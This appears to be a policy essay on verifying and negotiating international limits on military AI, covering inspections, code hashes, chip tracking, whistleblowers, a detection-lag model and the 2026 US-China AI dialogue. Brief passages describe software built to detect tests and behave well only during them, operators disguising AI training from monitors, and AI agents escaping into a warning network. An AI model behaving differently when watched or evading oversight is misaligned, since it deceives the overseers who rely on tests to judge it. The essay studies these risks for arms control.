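Limits on hardware last longer than limits on behaviour. A ship without missile tubes cannot gain them through a software update, but Lamberth and Scharre warn that an update could quickly change how an autonomous vessel behaves. A year of complying with the limits is therefore weak evidence of what the vessel will do in a crisis, and other navies would learn of a forbidden shot only when it happened. Outside observers also cannot see software used indoors, such as programs that assess missile warnings or search satellite images for launchers.

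### Inspections, test records and demonstrations

Inspectors allowed to board a ship can examine its electronics. *AI Verification*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests checking whether a weapon contains AI chips and which subsystems they control. If no AI chip connects to the firing circuit, an AI program running on those chips cannot fire the gun. The check needs no new technology, but it could miss a small AI program on an ordinary processor, and the navy could rewire the ship later.

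To detect later changes, inspectors could record a hash of the approved software. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and even a slight change to the file produces a different hash. A matching hash at the next visit would show that the stored code was the same, but not what the ship had run between visits or whether the code was safe to begin with. CSET also describes monitors that would keep checking a system after the inspectors had left by picking up the faint radio emissions of its electronics.

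Continuous monitoring could raise dangerous false alarms. Lamberth and Scharre imagine an army that installs a harmless improvement just before a conflict and sets off an alert, which its rival mistakes for a breach. They also suggest building the approved code into the hardware, for example in memory that nobody can rewrite. That would prevent secret changes but make faults harder to fix.

Test records are less sensitive than code. A navy could show a rival how its vessels behaved in 1,000 trials, including some in which they lost contact with their operators. This would help the rival judge the risk of an accident, provided the navy had not left out the failures. In a live demonstration, foreign observers could choose the scenario on the day. However, software can be written to detect a test and behave well only while it lasts. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software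 that did this, reducing pollution only during emissions tests. Records and demonstrations are therefore more useful for preventing accidents, which neither side wants, than for catching a government that means to cheat.

A more ambitious idea is to fit drones with secure hardware that could prove to a rival how the drones make decisions. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), engineers might be able to adapt designs meant for data centres. The drones' owner could stop the verification at any moment, but the arrangement might still last if both sides wanted it and each could stop its own verification if the other did.

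### Records of attacks and of computing

If nobody can confirm in advance that a weapon needs a human command, investigators could check afterwards whether it received one. ICRAC (2018), an international committee of scholars on robot arms control, proposed that armies keep tamper-proof records of every engagement and give a treaty organisation the records it asks for. An army could store the sensor data and the operator's command, and send the organisation a hash of them at the time. If the army later altered the record, the hash would no longer match.

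Such a system could expose a false claim that an operator had ordered an attack. But it would miss an attack that the army never logged, and it could not show whether the operator had thought about the target or just pressed a button. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, also favours checking after the event, and draws on the methods investigators already use to examine captured or crashed drones. However, no treaty organisation has a right to see attack records.

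*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a logging system for data centres. Devices on every cable into or out of the building would calculate hashes of the traffic. The country checking compliance would receive only the hashes, and the operator could watch that link to make sure nothing else leaked. If that country later challenged a hash, the operator would have to send the original data to a secure facility, which would rerun the computation without showing the data to the inspectors.

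Inspectors could challenge a random sample of records instead of all of them. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *n* random challenges find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 challenges give a 96 per cent chance of this when one record in 1,000 is false. When one in a million is false, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent.

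That weakness matters for military uses because their results can contain very little data. The coordinates of 100 missile launchers fit into less than a kilobyte, and an officer could carry them out of the building on a sheet of paper. The system is also still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

### Chips and data centres

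Most recent technical work on verifying AI agreements concerns the largest models, because training them takes so much equipment. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They describe six largely independent ways to check such rules:

- security features inside the chips;
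- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure such things as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

The last three could begin with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and reaches a similar conclusion. Inspectors could already visit data centres, examine cloud companies' billing records and monitor electricity use. Software can recognise AI training from a computer cluster's activity with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work. Tracking a chip's location should be possible soon. Trusted computers would send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply, and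 since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is nearby.

The methods that a treaty would need most are the least developed. They include meters on chips that count calculations, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to spread them widely enough. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology. But more access worsens the conflict between transparency and security. Governments could gain experience by checking exported chips first, for instance through live video tours of data centres that an auditor directs, as *Near-Term Verification Methods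 for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find hidden data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. It cites data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands of the rest, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

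These methods could support a limit on training very large models but would help much less with limits on particular military uses. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for a narrow military application. Software that recognises launchers is probably one such application. Chip controls might do more to limit the use of cyber agents in huge numbers, although a single attack can be cheap, as the British tests showed.

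### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Spies and defectors can reveal what a program is for, which no sensor can measure. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Governments could use their existing intelligence agencies to look for breaches, and they could agree to protect employees who report one to an international body. That protection would be hard to guarantee in a country that treats such reports as treason.

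Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of whistleblowing is unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose everyone who knows about a violation has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it in a given year is about 92 per cent if 500 people know and about 5 per cent if ten do. Building a secret missile force takes thousands of workers, but a handful of programmers could connect a legal image-recognition program to a legal missile-guidance program.

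A government that discovers a breach may also be reluctant to publish the evidence, since that could expose its source. If rivals agreed not to enter one another's nuclear command networks, they would give up one of the few ways to learn what software those networks run.

### How late detection can come

A method of checking compliance has to catch cheating early enough that the cheating brings no net benefit, but it does not have to catch every breach immediately. A simple model shows how early is enough.

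Suppose two rival governments choose in every period whether to keep a limit or cheat. If both keep it, each gains 3 per period. A government that cheats gains 5 per period until its rival detects it, after which they compete openly and each gains 1 per period. Governments value the future less than the present, so a gain one period later counts for a fraction *d* as much.

Keeping the limit for ever is worth 3/(1 − *d*). If detection takes *k* periods, cheating is worth:

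5(1 − *dᵏ*)/(1 − *d*) + *dᵏ*/(1 − *d*)

Restraint is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4*dᵏ*, that is, if *dᵏ* is at least one half. With *d* at 0.9, *dᵏ* is 0.53 after six periods and 0.48 after seven, so the agreement holds with a detection lag of six periods but not seven.

| Gain from cheating, per period | Value of *d* | Longest lag at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 10 periods |
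| 5 | 0.9 | 6 periods |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2 periods |
| 5 | 0.8 | 3 periods |
| 5 | 0.95 | 13 periods |

A government that expects war soon cares less about later periods, so its *d* falls. An agreement that holds with a six-month lag in calm times might hold with a lag of only three months in a crisis, when inspectors may also have more trouble getting in.

Restraint can also hold when detection is uncertain. If inspectors have the same chance of catching a cheat in every period, restraint holds when that chance is at least (1 − *d*)/*d*, or about 11 per cent when *d* is 0.9. At 11 per cent, detection would take nine periods on average. This average can exceed the fixed limit of six because the cheat also risks losing its gains almost immediately.

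The lag matters only once the cheater benefits. The Soviet Union gained no military benefit from the Krasnoyarsk radar because it never operated, but forbidden software can be useful on its first day of use.

The model leaves out several things that make software agreements harder. It assumes that a cheat loses its advantage once its rival finds out, but a country that secretly located every enemy launcher might need the information only once. Daley makes a similar point about AI training: if monitors detect a forbidden project after the developer has finished and copied the AI model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. The model also omits false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. It ignores the burden of monitoring, although a shorter lag may require inspections that neither side can safely allow. Finally, it assumes that the victim responds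 to the cheating it discovers.

### Whether an unverifiable limit is worth having

Dodge and Hochberg object that when some countries cheat on a limit, the countries that obey it are harmed. This objection is strongest when nobody can verify compliance. They also note that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to stop it. Verified agreements can therefore fail too, because detection does not deter cheating if no response follows.

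The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is better evidence for their view. It has no inspectors, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted this only in 1992. The United States kept its promise and lost little militarily, since President Nixon had already given up these weapons in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons deterred attacks. But the treaty did not protect Americans from the diseases that Soviet scientists were preparing as weapons.

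Other unverified limits have worked better. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and foreign bases. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Both countries withdrew thousands of weapons without agreeing to any inspections. American officials later complained that Russia had not finished. Each government wanted the other's weapons out of the field and had little use for many of its own. Lamberth and Scharre mention cases with no formal agreement, such as American and Soviet restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons. They also note that Britain, France and the Soviet Union accepted the 1925 ban on poison gas only on condition that they would no longer be bound if others broke it.

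Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and called this a fragile choice because nothing in such agreements slows their collapse when trust declines. Governments often accept agreements without oversight, but the figure does not measure whether they comply with them.

The most important factor is whether a country would want to keep the limit even if its rival cheated. If the payoff from cheating in the model were 2 instead of 5, restraint would hold even if nobody could detect a breach. Rules on confirming nuclear warnings probably meet this condition, and a rule against letting software fire first in peacetime does to a lesser degree.

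A promise not to track missile launchers cannot be checked, and it could do harm if the launchers' owner trusted it and bought fewer decoys. If the owner did not trust it and hid its launchers as carefully as before, the promise would make little difference. It could also cause a new quarrel, because a government accused of secret tracking would find it as hard to prove its innocence as Iraq did.

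Rivals can also limit an agreement to what they can check. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, rather than a scientific finding. Later that year the two countries banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which were the hardest to distinguish from earthquakes. Both kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

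## Agreements between two powers and agreements among many

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain wrote the 1963 test ban treaty and then opened it to all other states, more than 100 of which joined. France and China refused, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty still ended most atmospheric testing, because the three countries that wrote it had carried out the great majority of the tests. A few powers could similarly limit some military uses of AI by agreeing among themselves, but for other uses their agreement would not be enough.

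### Who has to take part

The number of parties a limit needs depends on how many states have the capability, and on whether one outsider could undo the benefit. Few navies could search an ocean for missile submarines, so two or three powers could agree to stop. They would also need their allies' help. If the United States stopped following Chinese submarines but Japan continued and shared its data with the United States, China would be hardly any safer.

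Cyber tools spread much further. The United States, Russia and China could order their agencies to stay out of one another's nuclear command networks, but a small private group might still break in. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, shares the worry that a government could mistake such a break-in for deliberate escalation. Preventing these intrusions would require many states to police the companies and criminals on their territory.

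| Limit | Who has to take part | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| **No tracking of submarines or mobile launchers** | The two or three powers concerned, and allies that share data with them | Sell satellite images or pass on sensor data |
| **No hacking of nuclear command** | The nuclear powers for their own agencies; most states for private groups | Break in and let a nuclear power take the blame |
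| **Rules for encounters between uncrewed vessels** | Any two navies that often meet | Little, unless it sails in the same waters |
| **No armed uncrewed vehicles near nuclear bases** | The nuclear powers, and any state that might attack the bases | Launch cheap drones, as Ukraine did in 2025 |
| **Human decision on nuclear use** | The nine nuclear-armed states | Nothing, since it has no nuclear weapons to launch |

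Rules of conduct can work between pairs of states. After the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, Moscow signed similar agreements with Britain, France, Japan and others, and none depended on the rest. Limits on the number of weapons are harder to keep between two parties. Suppose the United States and China each agreed to own no more than 20 submarine-hunting drones. The United States would want more than that against Russia, and a fleet built for the Atlantic could reach the Pacific within weeks. A cap therefore has to include every country that either party is arming against.

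### Breadth, content and legal form

Adding parties usually weakens a text if each of them can block it. Suppose negotiators begin with ten clauses, and each state has a 0.9 probability of accepting any given clause, independently of the other states. If *n* states each have a veto, an average of 10 × 0.9*ⁿ* clauses survive. That is about eight clauses with two states, seven with three, one with 20, and almost none with the 128 members of the CCW.

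Real governments negotiate in blocs and trade one clause for another, so they lose less of a draft than this. But in the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, a few objectors similarly got many of the draft's clauses removed. Majority voting, as in the UN General Assembly, would preserve more of the content, but the objectors would stay out of the agreement.

Governments also have to choose between a treaty and a political promise. An American president needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, which can take years, and the software may have changed by then. A president can make a political promise almost immediately, but a successor can drop it just as quickly. Treaties can also be short-lived. President George W. Bush had to give only six months' notice to leave the ABM Treaty.

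A treaty is probably worth the delay if inspectors must enter military bases or a country must destroy expensive weapons, because legislatures will want a say in both. A rule about which uncrewed ship may fire first could instead be an agreement between governments with a yearly meeting to review incidents, like the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the Senate did not vote on.

### The texts on responsible use

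The broadest agreements on military AI contain principles for using it responsibly. The American declaration of 2023 lists ten measures that endorsing governments should take, including having senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, training operators to recognise automation bias, testing systems throughout their working lives, and being able to switch off any that behave unexpectedly.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Afina writes in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that the first, held in The Hague in February 2023, put the subject on many governments' agendas. About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported its Call to Action, which was little more than an invitation to use the technology responsibly and keep talking. The 2024 Seoul summit produced a more specific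 text that included the clause on nuclear weapons, but China did not endorse it.

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The organisers held five regional consultations beforehand, and the United States joined the one for Europe and North America. The summit's declaration was not binding, but ECDPM reports that the United States and China both refused to sign it. According to Reuters, 35 of the 85 countries present signed it.

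The General Assembly took up military AI in December 2024 with resolution 79/239. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that multilateral talks had until then covered only autonomous weapons, whereas the resolution recognised a wide range of military uses and called on states to examine them. It affirmed that international law applies to AI at every stage of its life cycle and asked governments to submit their views. A follow-up resolution a year later called for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026.

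| Text | What it asks of states | Who supported it | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US declaration, 2023** | Ten measures on oversight, training, testing and safeguards | 58 states by November 2024 | China, Russia |
| **Call to Action, The Hague, 2023** | Responsible use and further discussion | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
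| **Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024** | Principles, including human control over nuclear weapons | More than 60 states, including the United States | China, Russia |
| **Declaration, A Coruña, 2026** | Twenty principles on responsibility, testing and chains of command | 35 states | United States, China |
| **UN resolution 79/239, 2024** | Respect for existing law; views on risks and opportunities | 159 states | Russia and North Korea voted against |

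The summits lost support from major powers as their texts became more specific, which the trade-off between breadth and content would predict. That trade-off is only part of the explanation, because the American refusal in 2026 also followed a change of president. ECDPM blames the Trump administration for undermining an effort that the previous administration had led.

### How far the principles reduce strategic risk

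Principles of responsible use help most in preventing accidents. An army that tests its drones in unfamiliar conditions and can switch them off is less likely to fire on a rival's ship by mistake. Training against automation bias could also make officers more sceptical of a false warning.

They do much less about a country's fear of losing its nuclear forces. A country with software that finds another country's mobile missile launchers could test it thoroughly, keep records that auditors can check, train the analysts who use it and have a general approve every search. The software would then satisfy almost every principle in the table, but it would still frighten the country that owns the launchers.

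According to Afina, participants in the regional consultations repeatedly raised the risks of escalation between nuclear-armed states and of military AI spreading to armed groups. But they mainly concluded that states should now put the existing principles into practice through better procurement, guidance and training. Although these steps are sensible, an army could complete all of them without giving up any capability that a rival fears.

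Persi Paoli and colleagues propose a permanent UN platform on military AI that would also develop confidence-building measures. This could give states a common vocabulary for incidents. Regional organisations could then adapt the measures to the concerns of governments in their region, such as organised crime in Latin America and clashes at sea in Asia.

### What China and Russia want

China's position paper on military AI, submitted to the CCW in December 2021, addressed strategic risk more directly than anything in the American declaration. China asked major countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and warned of miscalculation and damage to the global strategic balance. However, China did not name a capability it would give up, and such a general plea suits the country that is behind.

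In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the Chinese scholar Xiao Qian (2025), of Tsinghua University, describes the rivalry between the United States and China as a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other less secure. Xiao writes that China sees American export controls as an attempt to contain it. The paper recommends that the two governments mark out the sensitive areas where they cannot cooperate, stop enlarging those areas, work together on the rest, and keep official channels open during a crisis. Xiao also wants a global mechanism under the UN, but would begin by building trust between the two powers.

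Russia has been more consistently opposed. It voted against resolution 79/239 and prefers the CCW to any other forum for autonomous weapons. If it took the same view of other military AI, it would have nowhere to negotiate about false warnings or the tracking of nuclear forces, which the CCW does not cover.

Russia has preferred to deal directly with the United States on nuclear weapons. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep observing the limits in New START for a year after the treaty ended, if the United States did the same and took no steps that upset the balance of deterrence. He was thinking mainly of American missile defences, but software that could find Russian launchers would upset the balance for the same reason.

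### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, so for the first time in decades no treaty limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. President Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty instead of an extension.

The treaty had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 18 inspections a year, and required them to exchange data regularly. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Still, a limit on tracking launchers would have been easier to add to a working treaty that had inspectors and a commission for settling disputes than to negotiate separately.

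The end of the caps also changes how a country can respond to better tracking. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher has a 37 per cent chance of destroying all of a force of 100, but only about a 5 per cent chance of destroying all of a force of 300. A government that fears AI tracking now has a strong reason to build more launchers, and no treaty prevents it from doing so. But the attacker can build more missiles too, and both may end up with larger forces without feeling any safer.

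The Trump administration also wants China to accept nuclear limits. China has refused three-way talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, while Russia has argued that Britain and France should be included too. Each demand for more parties has a reasonable basis, but together they make an agreement less likely. Limits on conduct avoid some of this difficulty, because countries with unequal arsenals can make the same promise not to interfere with warning systems.

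### The American-Chinese dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the two sides wanted different things. China seemed to treat the talks, like earlier ones on climate, as a way to steady the whole relationship. The Americans sent officials from the National Security Council and the State Department to discuss misuse and security.

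The governments did not meet on the subject again for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing. President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to resume talks.

At their Washington summit in September, the United States and China agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The American government's account is in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government's is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages together.

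| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Subject** | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The texts are close enough to suggest that officials negotiated them together. The main difference is the name of the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that according to the White House both sides had agreed to call it super intelligence, but China's English text did not use that term. The difference hardly matters while Trump uses the term for all AI, but it could matter a great deal in a binding agreement, because a government might claim that a program which only recognises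 lorries is not super intelligence and that the rules do not cover it.

Neither passage defines an incident. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Neither passage mentions weapons, and the words "risks and benefits" are broad enough to include medicine and schools.

China separately listed a military measure, under which the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that the Chinese statement gave few details and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It also quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who thought working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make the relationship more durable.

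The division between the two measures could cause trouble. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials discussed early warnings of AI threats before the summit, and that Treasury Secretary Bessent led the American work on the channel. If an AI agent entered a military warning network, generals would need to talk to each other within minutes. The governments should decide in advance which link they would use for such a message.

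### What came of the November talks

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him saying its purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

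The leaders met nine days later. Xinhua reported that they agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The phrase covers the whole relationship, including trade, not only nuclear deterrence. Xinhua's account does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or the military memorandum. The most specific result on military AI was therefore the understanding on human involvement that Bessent described afterwards.

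*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, from the American think tank Brookings, argues that two aims proposed for the dialogue are too ambitious for the next phase. Chris McGuire, a former official in the Biden administration, wants the dialogue to produce agreements that constrain Chinese AI and, modestly, American AI. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism, with red lines on cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. Trump's position supports the paper's view, since he said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. But the Shenzhen understanding, if Bessent described it correctly, is already a loose red line, so leaders may sometimes go further than their officials can.

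### Why a channel is not a limit

A communication channel lets one government tell another that something has happened, but it doesn't forbid anything. The United States could report every AI incident promptly and still track every Chinese launcher it could find.

The usefulness of a message also depends on how much the receiver trusts it. Suppose Chinese officers find foreign AI agents in a warning network and think an accident and a deliberate intrusion equally likely. They also expect that a government whose agents had escaped would report an accident 80 per cent of the time, and that one that had sent them on purpose would claim an accident 40 per cent of the time. If the government then says it was an accident, the officers should raise their probability of an accident from 50 to only 67 per cent. If the sender also had to hand over records that a guilty government could forge only 5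 per cent of the time, the probability would rise to 94 per cent.

A memorandum will help only if both sides also agree to keep talking when they are angry. Chinese leaders have withheld contact to apply pressure. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two ministries had had a telephone link since 2008. In July 2024, China broke off arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

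A channel for reporting incidents can still help two powers agree on a limit later. Officials must first agree on what counts as an incident, and their list will include conduct that both sides would rather avoid. If they agreed to report any uncrewed vessel that fires without orders, they would have most of the definition they need for a rule against letting software fire first. Regular reports would also show each side whether the other admits embarrassing mistakes.

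The Cold War offers a precedent. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to send notifications directly between their capitals. They signed the INF Treaty that December and used the centres to exchange the notifications it required. The United States and Russia later did the same for New START. The centres gave both treaties a tested channel for notifications, though leaders wanted the treaties for other reasons.

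### The objections to small and large agreements

Critics of two-power agreements point out that Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and has made no pledge like the one China made in 2024. This is a strong objection to an American-Chinese cap on forces, but a weak objection to rules for encounters in the South China Sea, where Russian ships are rarely involved.

Allies such as Japan, South Korea and the Philippines have a different complaint, that they would be close to any war between the United States and China but have no seat at the talks. They may also fear that the United States will trade away surveillance that protects them. American negotiators could consult them first, as they consulted European allies over the INF Treaty, and the two powers could let other states join the finished agreement. Smaller states would still lack an equal voice, but they would benefit if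 the agreement prevented a war.

The objection to broad forums is that they cannot bind the powers that matter most. ECDPM asks whether agreements have any effect when the most powerful countries openly sideline them. A ban on tracking nuclear forces would probably have no effect if only states without missile submarines adopted it, even if a hundred of them did.

Large agreements are much more useful for technology that spreads. Many states buy drones they cannot build, and common rules on testing and human control would affect which drones they order and how they use them. Many governments also prefer to negotiate in the UN, Afina reports, and are more likely to help stop criminals and smugglers if they took part in writing the rules. Broad texts can also include nuclear powers that a two-power deal would leave out. Pakistan endorsed the Seoul clause on human control of nuclear weapons,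 although it was not part of the promise Biden and Xi made two months later.
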